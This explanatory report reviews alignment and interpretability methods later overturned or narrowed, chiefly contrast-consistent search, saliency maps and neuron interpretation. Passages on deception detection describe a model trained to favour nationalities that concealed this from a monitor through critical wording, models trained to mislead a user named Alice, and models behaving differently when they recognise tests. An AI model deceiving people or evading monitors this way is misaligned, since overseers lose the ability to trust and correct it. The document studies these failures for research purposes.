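# Alignment research by humans that looked like progress and was later overturned

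## Background: how alignment methods are tested and what counts as overturned

Alignment research tries to make AI systems behave as the people responsible for them intend, and to find out whether they do. Much of it overlaps with interpretability, the study of what goes on inside trained neural networks. Both fields have produced methods that other researchers welcomed as advances and that later work overturned or narrowed. This has a lot to do with how people test the methods, because they can rarely observe what they most want to measure.

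### Why researchers measure alignment indirectly

*AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure*, an essay for general readers by Holden Karnofsky on Cold Takes, compares testing AI with testing cars. Crash tests give manufacturers a fairly good idea of what happens in a real collision, and drivers then try the car where there is little traffic. If a fault still slips through, the worst case is usually some accidents and a recall. An AI system that might try to take power from people can't be tested this way, because giving it a real opportunity would be too dangerous. Its good behaviour while developers can still retrain it or switch it off is weak evidence of how it would behave once they can't. Karnofsky grants that some faults, such as toxic language, are easy to test for, but testing gets harder as the damage a fault could do increases.

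*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026), a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, describes this difficulty as a missing feedback signal. People who work on a model's abilities can train it, score it on a benchmark, change the training and repeat. Alignment researchers need to know whether a deployed model will take a harmful action, but they cannot wait for that to happen, so they study substitutes such as honesty tests, small models deliberately built with a fault, and measurements of a network's internal activity. Someone then has to judge how much these substitutes reveal about the deployed model, and the paper lists this among the tasks where people make systematic errors of judgement.

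Other sciences also rely on indirect evidence and correct their mistakes through repeated testing. Physicists believed for decades that an aether carried light, until further experiments led them to abandon the idea. The paper argues that this correction may come too late in alignment, since one over-optimistic verdict could put a dangerous system into use before the next experiment. That seems right for very capable systems. It applies less to the methods of the past several years, which researchers mostly tried on models too weak to do great harm, so later work could still correct mistakes.

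The most direct substitute is a simulated scenario. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), also from the AI Security Institute, places a model in scenarios where it works as a research assistant inside an AI laboratory. The researchers compare these scenarios with records of ordinary work by the institute's own staff using Claude Code, a coding agent, to see whether models can tell the two apart. This matters because a model that recognises a test may act differently in it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) mentions a case in which an outside evaluator declined to give any verdict on a frontier model's alignment because the model so often said that it was in a test.

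The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that benchmark scores alone do not reliably predict behaviour in real use. It cites a medical study of more than 300,000 real interactions in which models with strong scores still gave unsafe or ambiguous answers. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), which covers ten known failures, also describes its evaluations as only proxies for misalignment in deployment. It did not test whether the improvements it reports survive extensive further training.

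### The vocabulary, on a toy example

Suppose a language model receives two questions, one about how to dig a well and one about how to poison a well. At each layer, the model computes a list of numbers, called the *activation*, for the text. Real activations have hundreds or thousands of numbers, but in this example each has three. The poisoning question gives (2, 0, 1) and the digging question gives (−1, 3, 0.5).

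A *direction* is a vector of length one in the same space that researchers think represents one piece of information, here whether a request is harmful. If the direction is (0.6, 0, 0.8), multiplying the numbers pairwise and adding them up gives 2 × 0.6 + 0 × 0 + 1 × 0.8 = 2.0 for the poisoning question and −0.2 for the digging question. A *linear probe* is a small classifier that computes this sum and compares it with a threshold. With a threshold of 1, the probe flags the poisoning question but not the digging question. Researchers normally find the direction by training on examples labeled with the right answer, but contrast-consistent search, one of the methods at issue, is designed to find it without labels.

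A probe that works shows that the information is present in the activation, but not that the model uses it. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, distinguishes correlation from causation for this reason. One way to test for causation is *ablation*, which means removing or neutralising a component and seeing what the model loses. In the example, subtracting the part of (2, 0, 1) that lies along the direction leaves (0.8, 0, −0.6), which scores zero on the probe. If the model refused the poisoning question before the subtraction and answers it afterwards, the direction probably had something to do with the refusal.

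A *baseline* is the simplest existing method for the same job. For detecting harmful requests, it might be a search for the word "poison" or a prompt that asks the model whether the request is harmful. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Google DeepMind's interpretability team advises researchers to try prompting and similar tools first and to design new methods only if those fail. But a baseline takes effort to set up well, and a researcher with a new method has little reason to make that effort.

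A *proxy metric* is a measurable score that stands in for the property that matters. If the makers of the probe write five hundred questions and report its accuracy on them, that accuracy is a proxy for how well the probe would pick out harmful requests from real users. Sometimes a proxy is the only option. Sparse autoencoders, networks that rebuild an activation from a few active units out of many, are supposed to recover the features a model uses, but *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) points out that nobody knows a language model's true features. Researchers can't compare the units with the true features, so they rank autoencoders by proxy metrics and build on the highest-scoring variant.

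A *downstream task* is a practical job outside the method's own scores. An autoencoder's own scores include how few units it needs and how faithfully it rebuilds the activation, while a downstream task might be keeping poisoning questions out of a live service. *SAEBench* (2025), a suite of tests for autoencoders, argues that the field had concentrated on the trade-off between those two scores and that downstream performance matters as well. But a downstream task is also a stand-in for safety, since a filter that stops poisoning questions today may be no help against a system that conceals its aims. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025), Neel Nanda, whose team wrote the DeepMind statement, asks for "proxy tasks" that connect to concrete safety goals.

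### Four ways for a result to fail

The simplest failure is a wrong measurement. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a 2009 study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and ran the standard analysis of the time. The analysis found brain regions that predicted the emotions in the pictures, because it tested many points in the brain without correcting for chance hits. A dead salmon is a good *null model*, a system known to lack what the analysis is looking for. For neural networks, the usual null model is the same architecture with random weights. If a method finds its pattern there too, its results on the trained network need further justification.

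A measurement can also be right and mean something else. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives the case of a probe's accuracy offered as evidence that the network computes the concept, when all it establishes is that a classifier can read the concept off the activations. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, a paper urging machine-learning conferences to open a track for refutations, find the same thing well beyond interpretability: results that anyone can reproduce, wrapped in a misleading story. One of their examples concerns networks that learned to keep track of their own position. Several papers, one of them in *Nature*, reported that patterns known from mammalian brains had emerged in these networks naturally. The patterns were there, but later work found that the researchers had put them in through subtle design choices. (Schaeffer led some of that later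 work, so this is a critic's account.)

Some methods work as promised but add nothing, because a simpler method does as well. Schaeffer and colleagues cite a prize-winning 2022 paper that proposed training on a condensed version of a dataset to protect privacy. Critics replied that the method gave no more privacy than a naive baseline and that a standard technique beat it. Interpretability research is vulnerable to the same failure. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026) lists too little comparison with alternatives among the field's main weaknesses. It attributes this partly to incentives, because new methods in mainstream machine learning have to show gains on established benchmarks, while interpretability has no agreed sign of success.

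Finally, a result may hold up, and no simpler method may match it, but it may still have no practical use. Orgad and colleagues call interpretability work actionable if it leads people to make a decision outside interpretability that they would not otherwise have made. At a 2025 workshop on actionable interpretability, 21.8% of the submitted papers had at least one reviewer who marked them as not actionable enough.

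It is debatable whether a finding that nobody can apply counts as a failure. Orgad and colleagues defend exploratory work, and a finding about a network can be true without being useful. The sensible test is whether what the paper claimed holds up. If a method doesn't help to catch harmful requests, that refutes a paper that said it would, but not one that said only that a network represents harmfulness in a certain way. Similarly, a detector that works as well with less compute refutes a claim to have built the best detector, but not a claim about mechanism. This test can be hard to apply because many papers are vague about use. Orgad and colleagues give "could inform safety research" as an example of the vaguest kind of promise.

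### Overturned, narrowed, durable

In this report, a result is *overturned* if its central claim failed, *narrowed* if the claim holds in a smaller scope than originally stated, and *durable* if the claim has survived serious tests. *False progress* is a result that people accepted as an advance although its central claim does not hold.

In a 2005 review, John Ioannidis sorted highly cited clinical studies in a similar way, as da Costa, Neves and Amaral (2024) recall in *Estimating the replicability of highly cited clinical research (2004–2018)*. Later research had confirmed 44% of the studies, contradicted 16%, and found smaller effects than the original for another 16%. The remaining 24% had gone unchallenged. The comparison with alignment is loose, because clinical replications test whether an effect appears again, while alignment researchers often reproduce a number but dispute what it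 means. The unchallenged category still applies directly to alignment, since a claim that nobody has seriously tested does not count as durable, however old or widely cited it is.

### Which cases qualify, and which never can

A method qualifies as a case if the public record shows both enthusiasm for it and a later published test of its central claim. Evidence of enthusiasm can be a prize, a prominent launch, a wave of follow-up papers or adoption by a laboratory. Either critics or the original authors may have run the test. Methods that passed also qualify.

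The rule excludes every error that nobody caught, and there may be many. When da Costa and colleagues looked for replications of 89 clinical studies, each with more than 2,000 citations, they found eligible ones for only 24. Of those 24 studies, 20 held up. In machine learning, people also find errors and then do not publish them. Schaeffer and colleagues describe a new optimizer, the algorithm that adjusts a network's weights during training, whose developers had compared it with a badly tuned competitor. The researcher who noticed said so on Twitter but never wrote a paper about it, reasoning that the field would not value one.

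So the known cases lean towards errors that were easy to expose, or that irritated someone enough to spend months on them. Nobody can compute a failure rate for alignment research from these cases, and they leave out the errors nobody caught, which matters more once AI systems do the research. The methods are listed below in order of date. Where a practice developed gradually, the year is that of a paper that tested it.

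- 2018: saliency maps, pictures that mark the parts of an image that counted most in a classifier's decision.
- 2021: naming a neuron after the texts that activate it most strongly.
- 2022: causal tracing, a search for the place in a network where it stores a fact.
- 2022: the indirect-object circuit, a set of components said to let a small language model finish a sentence with the right name.
- 2022: contrast-consistent search, which looks for a direction that separates true statements from false ones without labels.
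- 2023: sparse autoencoders for language models.
- 2023: subspace patching, which swaps part of an activation between two inputs along chosen directions.
- 2024: unlearning by disrupting a model's activations on hazardous topics.
- 2024: benchmark scores as a measure of how safe a model is.

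## Finding truth inside a model without labels

Contrast-consistent search (CCS) is a method for extracting a language model's knowledge from its activations without labels marking which answers are right. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) introduced it because training can lead models to produce false text. A model trained to imitate human text may repeat common misconceptions, and one trained to get high ratings from people may make errors that the raters can't spot. But knowing what is true helps with many tasks, so the network might represent the truth internally even when its output is false. If researchers could find that representation without labels, they could use it to check models that know more than their supervisors, and perhaps models that lie.

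### Contrast pairs, probe and loss

The method relies on a property that any representation of truth should have. Exactly one of "Yes" and "No" is the right answer to a clear-cut yes-or-no question, so the probabilities that each is right should add up to one. The researchers write out a question such as "Are cats mammals?" twice, once followed by "Yes" (x+) and once by "No" (x−), and call the two texts a contrast pair. They run both through the model and record the activation at the last word of each.

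The two activations differ partly just because one text ends in "Yes" and the other in "No". To remove this difference, the researchers subtract the average "Yes" activation from each "Yes" activation, and the average "No" activation from each "No" activation. They hope the main difference left within a pair is that one text is true and the other false.

A linear probe then turns each normalised activation into a number p between 0 and 1, the supposed probability that the text is true. Training adjusts the probe to make the following loss as small as possible, averaged over all the pairs:

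(p(x+) − (1 − p(x−)))² + min(p(x+), p(x−))²

The left-hand part is the consistency term, which is zero when the two probabilities add up to one. The right-hand part is the confidence term, which is zero when the probe gives one of the two texts a probability of zero. If the probe gives 0.9 to "Yes" and 0.2 to "No", the loss is 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05. Without the confidence term, a probe could get a loss of zero by answering 0.5 every time, but the term raises that probe's loss to 0.25.

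A probe that gives the same answer to every input does best by answering 0.4. Its consistency term is then (0.4 − 0.6)² = 0.04 and its confidence term is 0.4² = 0.16, for a total loss of 0.2. So a probe's loss is evidence that it has found something only if it is well below 0.2.

The loss also doesn't determine which of the two groups of answers is true. When evaluating the method, Burns and colleagues tried each group as the true one and kept the higher accuracy. They describe a way to identify the true group without labels, by joining a statement from each group with "and", which must produce a false statement. *Surely You're Lying, Mr. Model* (Bashkansky et al., 2023) later used this kind of logic to make the method fully unsupervised.

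### The first results

Burns and colleagues tested six models on ten datasets, including film reviews, news topics and reading questions, with the two answers equally common in each. CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy, excluding one model, T0, which had trained on nine of the ten datasets. Asking the models directly gave 62.8%, or 67.2% after the researchers adjusted the threshold so that each answer came up half the time. A supervised probe, which learns from the correct answers, reached 83.7%. CCS was also less sensitive to prompt wording, with a standard deviation in accuracy of 3.2 points across prompts, about half that of direct questions.

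CCS beat the baseline by only four points, and on one model, RoBERTa, it did two points worse. The test with misleading prompts was probably more exciting. The researchers put absurd answers before each question, such as that the 1992 Olympics took place on the moon, hoping the model would imitate them. For one model, UnifiedQA, the accuracy of direct questions fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of CCS rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. CCS seemed able to recover what a model knows even when its answers are wrong.

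The evidence was weaker than it looked. The misleading text had little effect on most of the other models. Burns and colleagues also report that text with correct answers had a similar effect on UnifiedQA, so the strange format may simply have confused the model. They say they didn't test CCS on a model that lies, because they knew of no suitable set-up.

None of this dampened the enthusiasm much. A curator of the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for alignment research, wrote that people had often described CCS as one of the biggest recent advances in practical alignment work, and that dozens of people the curator knew of had wanted to start research in this direction. The comment appeared under a later post by Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, a Google team that became the method's most thorough critics. The team had been "pretty excited" themselves, and spent a lot of time trying to build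 a deception detector by comparing what CCS found in the activations with the model's output.

### How much of the accuracy comes from the loss

Principal component analysis is a century-old technique that finds the direction along which a set of points varies most, whether or not that direction has anything to do with truth. Burns and colleagues applied it to the differences between the two activations in each pair and split the results at zero. This gave 70.1% accuracy, against 71.2% for CCS. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) credits Scott Emmons with pointing out that, since the older method gets roughly 97–98% of the performance, most of it comes from the contrast pairs and the new loss may not matter much. That ratio is a little generous, because principal component analysis gets about 95% of the gain over the 50% that guessing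 would give, but Emmons's point still holds. The result was already in the original paper, where Burns and colleagues read it as an encouraging sign that truth is a prominent feature and easy to find.

The likeness has a mathematical reason. Let a be the score of x+ along some direction and b the score of x−. After normalisation both average zero, so the variance of a − b is the average of a² plus the average of b², minus twice the average of a × b. The squares are large when the scores are extreme, much like the confidence term, and the product is very negative when the two scores have opposite signs, much like the consistency term. So principal component analysis on contrast pairs favours something close to what the CCS loss favours. This slightly weakens Farquhar and colleagues' claim that principal component analysis ignores the consistency of knowledge entirely. It doesn't justify the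 CCS loss, though, since the method does almost as well without it.

In *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find* (2023), Fabien Roger tested CCS with a modified version of the original code. He used two of the original models, UnifiedQA and GPT-J, and only the datasets where a supervised probe reached at least 90% accuracy. In one result that favoured CCS, a single probe for all the datasets did about as well as a separate probe for each, which suggests that CCS finds something the tasks have in common.

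Roger's other results were less favourable to CCS. Untrained probes with random weights averaged 75% accuracy on some of the easy datasets. This is partly because each probe's answers can be read in two opposite ways and the better one is scored, so a probe that is right 30% of the time counts as right 70% of the time. Comparing CCS with 50% therefore makes it look better than it is, and Roger asked later work to compare against untrained probes instead. In reply, Burns agreed that this baseline was needed but doubted that random probes would do so well on most models and datasets. He also objected to Roger's summary that CCS beat them by less than "a huge margin", since going from 75% to 95% accuracy cuts the errors to a fifth.

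Roger also tested whether the direction that CCS finds is the only one. He ran CCS repeatedly, requiring each new direction to be at right angles to all the earlier ones, until he had 20 probes. Their average accuracy fell only slightly. For UnifiedQA, it went from 92% to 91% after he removed the first direction. He concluded that there are many truth-like directions, and that picking out the one that represents the model's beliefs might be hard.

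Burns made a good argument against this reading. If true and false statements form two well-separated clusters in a space with thousands of dimensions, many different planes will separate them. Roger gives the simplest case: if every true statement sits at (1, 1, …, 1) and every false one at (−1, −1, …, −1), each coordinate alone classifies them perfectly. Twenty different probes may therefore all be detecting the same distinction. Another of Roger's experiments fits this view. When he removed the single direction that connects the average true statement to the average false one, the accuracy of both CCS and supervised probes dropped to about 50%. Burns's argument doesn't show whether the two clusters are "true" and "false" or, say, "what people would call true" and "what people would call false", because these coincide on every dataset in the study.

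The remaining dispute was about the loss on questions that the probe had not trained on. Roger found that this loss was sometimes above 0.2, which is worse than the loss of a probe that always answers 0.4. The probe often treated both "Yes" and "No" as true, or both as false. Burns admitted that the histogram in the original paper showed only training data, and promised to make that clear. He added that he cared mainly about accuracy, and that a method without labels can always include the new questions in its training. That is a fair defence of CCS as a way of sorting answers, but it does little to support the idea behind the method, because a probe that accepts both a statement and its negation isn't using the property that was supposed to identify truth.

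Roger also found that adding "That's right!" after the answer sharply reduced the accuracy of unsupervised probes on GPT-J's last layer, while supervised probes stayed accurate. Probes on activations from eight layers earlier were much less sensitive to the added phrase.

### The proof that any yes/no property will do

Farquhar and colleagues challenged the central premise that few features other than truth satisfy the consistency property. For any property h that is either 1 or 0 for each question, even one unrelated to the answer, we can define a probe by p(x+) = h and p(x−) = 1 − h. The consistency term becomes (h − (1 − (1 − h)))² = (h − h)² = 0. The confidence term is the square of the smaller of h and 1 − h, which is also 0 because h is either 0 or 1. The total loss is therefore zero, the best possible, and the probe's averaged answer to each question is exactly h.

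Suppose h is 1 when the question has an even number of words and 0 otherwise. "Are cats mammals?" has three words, so the probe gives 0 to "Yes" and 1 to "No". "Is 22+59=237?" has two words if the sum counts as one, so the probe gives 1 to "Yes" and 0 to "No". Both answers are wrong, but the probe still has the lowest possible loss.

A companion theorem covers probes whose answers lie between 0 and 1. For any such probe and any way of sorting the questions into two groups, there is another probe with the same loss that sorts the questions that way. Wherever the original probe disagrees with the sorting, the new one replaces p by 1 − p for both texts in the pair. The two probabilities still miss adding up to 1 by the same amount, so the consistency term doesn't change. The confidence term doesn't change either, provided it treats numbers near 1 like numbers near 0. The original term measures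 only closeness to 0, so the team corrected it for the theorem and for their experiments.

Without normalisation, a probe that gives 1 to every text ending in "Yes" and 0 to every text ending in "No" has zero loss and answers "Yes" to every question. Burns and colleagues knew about this feature and used normalisation to remove it. The proof shows that an unlimited number of other features also allow zero loss.

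Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that their theorems show only that the bad probes exist, not that a linear probe can represent them or that training will find them. The probe that training produces depends on the model, the prompt and the training procedure, and it could be the right one. The researchers argue that the burden of proof lies with the method's proponents, because nobody has given a theoretical reason to expect the method to find knowledge rather than some other prominent feature. That seems right, but only experiments can show which it finds in practice.

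### Banana, Shed and Alice

The experiments used three language models: T5-11B, which the original paper had also tested; T5-FLAN-XXL, a version of T5-11B trained further to follow instructions; and Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters. Most experiments used three of the original datasets, covering film reviews, yes/no questions about a passage, and topics. The team tested CCS, principal component analysis, k-means (which sorts points into two clusters), random probes and a supervised probe. For each method, they trained probes from 50 random starting points and reported all of them, whereas Burns and colleagues had trained ten and kept the one with the lowest loss.

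The simplest test asked whether film reviews were positive or negative, with the word "Banana" added to the end of a random half of the prompts and "Shed" to the end of the others. On Chinchilla, principal component analysis and k-means sorted the reviews by the added word, and their accuracy on sentiment fell to chance. Results varied among the 50 CCS probes, which differed only in their random starting weights. A substantial number detected the added word with 100% accuracy.

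A commenter on the team's discussion post asked how this is possible. Both texts in a pair end in the same added word, so a probe that detects only "Banana" would give both the same probability, and its loss would be high. The probe must detect a combination, either "Banana" together with "positive" or "Shed" together with "negative". Normalisation doesn't remove this combination. One of the team replied that, based on unpublished plots, the models do seem to represent it along its own direction, but said it was speculation that this happens more widely. The result is clear on Chinchilla with film reviews but less uniform elsewhere. On the topic dataset, principal component analysis and k-means still found the right answers. The added words affected T5-FLAN-XXL less, though they still misled some of its CCS probes.

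The next test was more realistic than ending questions with "Banana". The prompt introduced Alice as an expert on film reviews and gave her a randomly chosen opinion of each one. The methods then predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. One mention of her opinion was enough to cause this in T5-11B and Chinchilla, while T5-FLAN-XXL needed about five. Farquhar and colleagues caution that the probe may track Alice's opinion, or may only detect whether the word in her opinion matches the word in the proposed answer.

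In the third test, the prompt never stated Alice's opinion on the text in question. It showed her sorting texts by topic correctly, except that she gave wrong answers for texts about companies because she disliked capitalism. On Chinchilla, almost half of the CCS probes gave Alice's wrong answer on company texts and did well on the other texts. This is the most worrying result for reading a model's own beliefs, because the probes had picked up a character's view that the model had to infer. It is also the weakest result, because principal component analysis and k-means mostly kept to the right topic, and T5-FLAN-XXL did well under both prompts.

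Farquhar and colleagues then removed the planted features and changed only the instructions, using questions that invite common misconceptions. On Chinchilla, the methods were more accurate when the prompt asked the model to interpret each question literally and avoid common myths than when they used the plain prompt. A method meant to detect what a model knows shouldn't depend on such wording. The differences were less systematic on the other two models.

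### What survives

In their post, the Google team estimated a more than 95% chance that CCS won't directly help with alignment strategies, and a 70% chance that the wider family of methods that look for consistency without labels won't either. Their main worry about the family is that a capable model can represent the beliefs of many people and characters, and all of these beliefs are about as consistent as its own. Burns had hoped there would be only a few truth-like features, so that researchers could check each one. To test their worry more directly, the team built a dataset of statements that went with a political stance and its mistaken beliefs. They expected CCS to find those beliefs, but it found inconsistent, inaccurate probes instead. They still thought their hypothesis was right, with most of them 90–95% confident and one 75% confident, but they were less sure than before the experiment.

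By this report's definitions, the claim that logical consistency picks out what a model knows is overturned. The proof removes the theoretical argument for it, and the experiments show that the method does pick out other features in practice. Contrast pairs still make it possible to sort true answers from false ones without labels, on clean questions where truth is the most prominent difference. Burns and colleagues had shown that this works across quite different tasks, and Roger confirmed it. Burns said he had never claimed to find a uniquely good direction, and that he doubted whether current models have beliefs "in any deep sense". The paper's abstract had more boldly described discovering "what language models know, distinct from what they say".

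Angsten and Hays (2023), in *Ground-Truth Label Imbalance Impairs the Performance of Contrast-Consistent Search*, found that CCS does worse when one answer is more common than the other. The original study's balanced datasets had hidden this problem, which matters for lie detection because lies are probably rare. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) traces errors in CCS to its normalisation step, which removes the most prominent difference between the two texts but may leave something other than knowledge as the next most prominent. Schouten and Bloem (2025) rewrote CCS as an eigenvalue problem, which has an exact solution and needs no training from random starting points. Their version takes less compute, is easier to analyse and has similar accuracy, but similar accuracy on the same kind of task isn't evidence that CCS finds knowledge.

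### Label-free training since 2025

The most successful method to come out of this idea uses the model's predictions instead of its activations. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025), which Burns and Roger coauthored, introduces internal coherence maximization. The method searches for a set of labels that are consistent with one another according to a pretrained model, one that has learned to predict text but has had no further training as an assistant. It scores a set by its mutual predictability, which is how well the model can guess each label when given all the others, minus the number of logical contradictions, such as two different answers to the same sum both being labeled correct.

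Trying every possible set of labels would take far too long, so the method searches step by step. It starts with about eight examples and random labels. It then picks another example, gives it the label to which the model assigns the highest probability given the rest, fixes any contradictions, and keeps the change if the score goes up. It sometimes keeps a change that lowers the score, which helps it escape a bad start, but it does this less often as the search goes on. Finally, the researchers train the model on the resulting labels.

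The method matched training on the correct labels on two of three benchmarks, one for common misconceptions and one for checking mathematics. On the third, about helpful and harmless answers, it beat training on crowdworkers' labels. Models far outperform people at guessing which of two blog posts a man wrote, and on that task the method reached 80%, the same as training on correct labels, while human annotators got 60%. Wen and colleagues at first thought the results were "clearly too good to be true". They reran the method on a copy of the data without any labels, and one of them replicated it on another model with separate code. Most of the original CCS claims got less checking before publication.

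They also trained an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet, using labels from this method instead of human labels. On average it matched its human-supervised counterpart, scoring higher on chat and safety and lower on mathematics and coding. The scores came from a production reward model, which is trained to grade answers, so the comparison depends on how accurate that model's grades are.

The method has the limit that Farquhar and colleagues would predict. Wen and colleagues tested it on a task in which the better poem was always the one that mentioned the sun, without telling the model this rule, and the method did no better than guessing. It finds the concept that a model would naturally apply to the task, so it can't find a preference that only the researchers know. The poem test doesn't show what happens when a rival concept is just as coherent as the right one, as Alice's opinions were.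 According to the argument about simulated characters, a consistent set of somebody else's beliefs could also score well.

*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) offers a theory of why such methods work. It treats the search for coherent labels as regularisation, a preference for simple explanations that stops a model from fitting noise, and uses the pretrained model to measure simplicity. On this account, a pretrained model is the best available measure because it has learned from the most data. The paper also notes that the search uses no labels but the full training process does, which makes the method semi-supervised overall. If the theory is right, the guarantee is only as good as the match between the training data and the question at hand, which is hardest to check on questions that people can't answer.

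### Testing a lie detector

Many people wanted CCS to catch models that know the truth but say something else. Internal coherence maximization doesn't attempt this, and in 2022 Burns and colleagues had no set-up for testing whether CCS could do it. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda of Google DeepMind argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) that the field still lacks such a set-up, and that this is the main bottleneck for research on deception detectors. To evaluate a detector, researchers need examples they can confidently label as deceptive or honest. The deception that matters most is strategic, meaning that a system systematically tries to cause a false belief in order to achieve something.

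Many supposed examples of deception don't clearly qualify. An opossum that plays dead fools predators by instinct, whereas a poker player who bluffs acts on a belief about what the opponent will think. Researchers have trained a model to give wrong answers whenever the user's name is Alice, but it is probably carrying out a trained response and isn't trying to mislead Alice. A harder case is a model trained with reinforcement learning to summarise loan applications for a second copy of itself. The training rewarded it for favouring some nationalities, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model learned to describe the disfavoured applicants in more critical language, which the monitor missed. This may be planned concealment or a reflex, and the summaries alone aren't enough to tell which.

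Role-play causes a different problem. Assistants rarely deceive on their own, so researchers often put them in a fictional scenario that encourages deception. It is then unclear whether the model is deceiving anyone or following an instruction to play a deceptive character. Prompts can also change what a model treats as true, so a model that contradicts what it said in another conversation may seem to be lying when it is being consistent with the new context. Much as with Alice, nobody can be sure whose belief the measurement picks up.

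Smith and colleagues consider five ways around these difficulties and expect most of them to run into similar ones. Researchers could ignore a model's motives and look only for statements it believes to be false, but they would still have to establish what it believes. They could take labels from the model's written reasoning, which Smith and colleagues consider sound for current models but perhaps not for future ones. They could fine-tune models to deceive, or collect cases of deception from ordinary use. Or they could train detectors on simple cases and hope that the detectors also work on complex ones. That has often worked in machine learning, but researchers can't check whether it has worked here without some genuine complex cases.

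They advise researchers to vary the situation and watch what changes, and they compare this to testing a dog that whines at the door to get into the garden. If the dog keeps whining when its owner is plainly sceptical, it has probably learned a habit, but if it adjusts to what the owner seems to believe, the case for calling it deception is stronger. Researchers can test a language model the same way by editing its prompt to change what it has reason to believe about its audience, then checking whether its answers change to match.

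## Examples and pictures that convinced too early

Smith and colleagues recommend varying a prompt and watching what changes, but this is slow. Showing a few striking examples is a quicker way to make a case about a network. Researchers might list the ten sentences that most strongly activate one *neuron*, a single number within an activation. If all ten are questions about songs, a reader will probably conclude that the neuron detects songs. Sentences about songs that leave the neuron inactive would be evidence against this, as would sentences about other things that activate it a little less strongly, but a list of the ten strongest includes neither.

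### Saliency maps and random weights

A saliency map is a heat map of the pixels that supposedly mattered most to an image classifier's decision. The simplest kind uses the *gradient*, which measures how much the classifier's score for, say, "bird" would change if a pixel changed slightly. Gradient maps tend to be noisy, so researchers developed many variants. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues point out in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) that visual appeal often guided this work.

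They devised a test that doesn't require knowing the right map. They took Inception v3, a classifier trained on a large photo collection, and replaced its learned weights with random numbers in 17 steps, working from the output back to the input. After each step they recomputed the maps for the same photos and compared them with the originals, by eye and with numerical measures of similarity. A network with random weights can't recognise a bird, so a map that reflects what the trained network learned should change a great deal.

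| Method | How it makes the map | Result with random weights |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Measures how the class score responds to each pixel | Map changes |
| GradCAM | Uses gradients at the last layer of image filters | Map changes |
| Gradient × input | Multiplies the gradient by the pixel's value | Looks similar, but signs scramble |
| Integrated gradients | Adds up gradients between a blank image and the real one, then multiplies by the input | Looks similar, but signs scramble |
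| Guided backpropagation | Discards negative values while computing the gradient | Map barely changes |
| Guided GradCAM | Multiplies GradCAM by guided backpropagation | Map barely changes |

Maps from integrated gradients and gradient × input can mislead when judged by eye. The outline of a junco, a small bird, stayed visible in the maps after the researchers had randomised several blocks of layers. But each pixel also has a sign showing whether it counted for or against the class. With the signs included, the correlation with the original map fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised.

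The outline survives because much of the map comes from the image itself. In a picture of a white digit on a black background, the background pixels are zero, so multiplying them by any gradient gives zero and the digit's shape remains. Maps that don't multiply by the input can still pick out edges. Adebayo and colleagues explained this for a network with one layer of filters, where the gradient at a pixel depends only on which nearby units are switched on. In a uniform patch, the same units are on everywhere, so every pixel gets the same value. The pattern changes at an edge, so the edge shows up even if the filter is random. An edge detector, which uses no classifier, produced pictures that closely resembled some of the saliency maps. People look at the bird's outline too, so they can easily accept it as the classifier's reason.

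Adebayo and colleagues also shuffled the training labels, so that they had no relation to the images, and trained networks until they had memorised more than 95% of them. These networks could only guess on new images, yet guided backpropagation still marked most of a handwritten zero as positive evidence. The researchers compare this to explaining a diagnosis from a CT scan and getting the same explanation after the diagnoses are assigned at random.

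A reply, *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021), found that the result of the weight test depends on the images. It used artificial tasks in which each picture contains several objects but only one determines the label. On these tasks, the plain gradient and guided backpropagation both passed, because they highlighted the object that mattered and their maps differed visibly from those of a random network. A likely reason for the earlier failure is that an ordinary photo often has one main object, so a map that traces its edges looks right whether or not the classifier has learned anything.

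The finding that guided backpropagation ignores the model holds for the images in the original test but is too strong as a general statement. The pictures are still unreliable as evidence, because nobody could have told by looking at them which ones depended on the classifier. Adebayo and colleagues called their paper a stepping stone towards stricter evaluation "rather than a verdict on existing methods".

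### One neuron, several meanings

Researchers often try to interpret a neuron in a language model by searching a collection of text for the sentences that activate it most strongly. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) did this for BERT, a Google language model. In a collection of questions from the website Quora, the ones that most strongly activated neuron 221 in the final layer asked about the meaning of songs by Eric Clapton, Johnny Cash and Tears for Fears, so the neuron seemed to have something to do with song titles.

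The team then ran the same search on the same unmodified model with sentences from Wikipedia. The top sentences now began with dates and reported events such as a stadium plan or an air battle. In a collection of novels, the top sentences described people pulling things out of pockets and briefcases. Each list was consistent but suggested a different meaning for the neuron.

To find out how common this is, the researchers took the top ten sentences for 25 randomly chosen neurons and for 33 random directions in activation space, which are arbitrary combinations of neurons. They also drew 29 sets of ten sentences at random. Two people judged each set without knowing whether it was a top-ten list or a random draw. Both found a pattern in 80% of the sets for neurons, 82% of those for random directions and 14% of the random draws. The neurons had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns across the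 datasets.

If a random direction yields a convincing theme as often as a neuron does, the theme isn't evidence that the neuron is a meaningful unit of the network. The patterns in the lists were real, since randomly drawn sentences rarely shared one, but they came largely from BERT placing similar sentences close together. The far end of almost any direction is therefore likely to fall in a cluster of sentences on one subject. The four datasets also occupy different regions of BERT's representation space, so the same direction ends in a different cluster in each.

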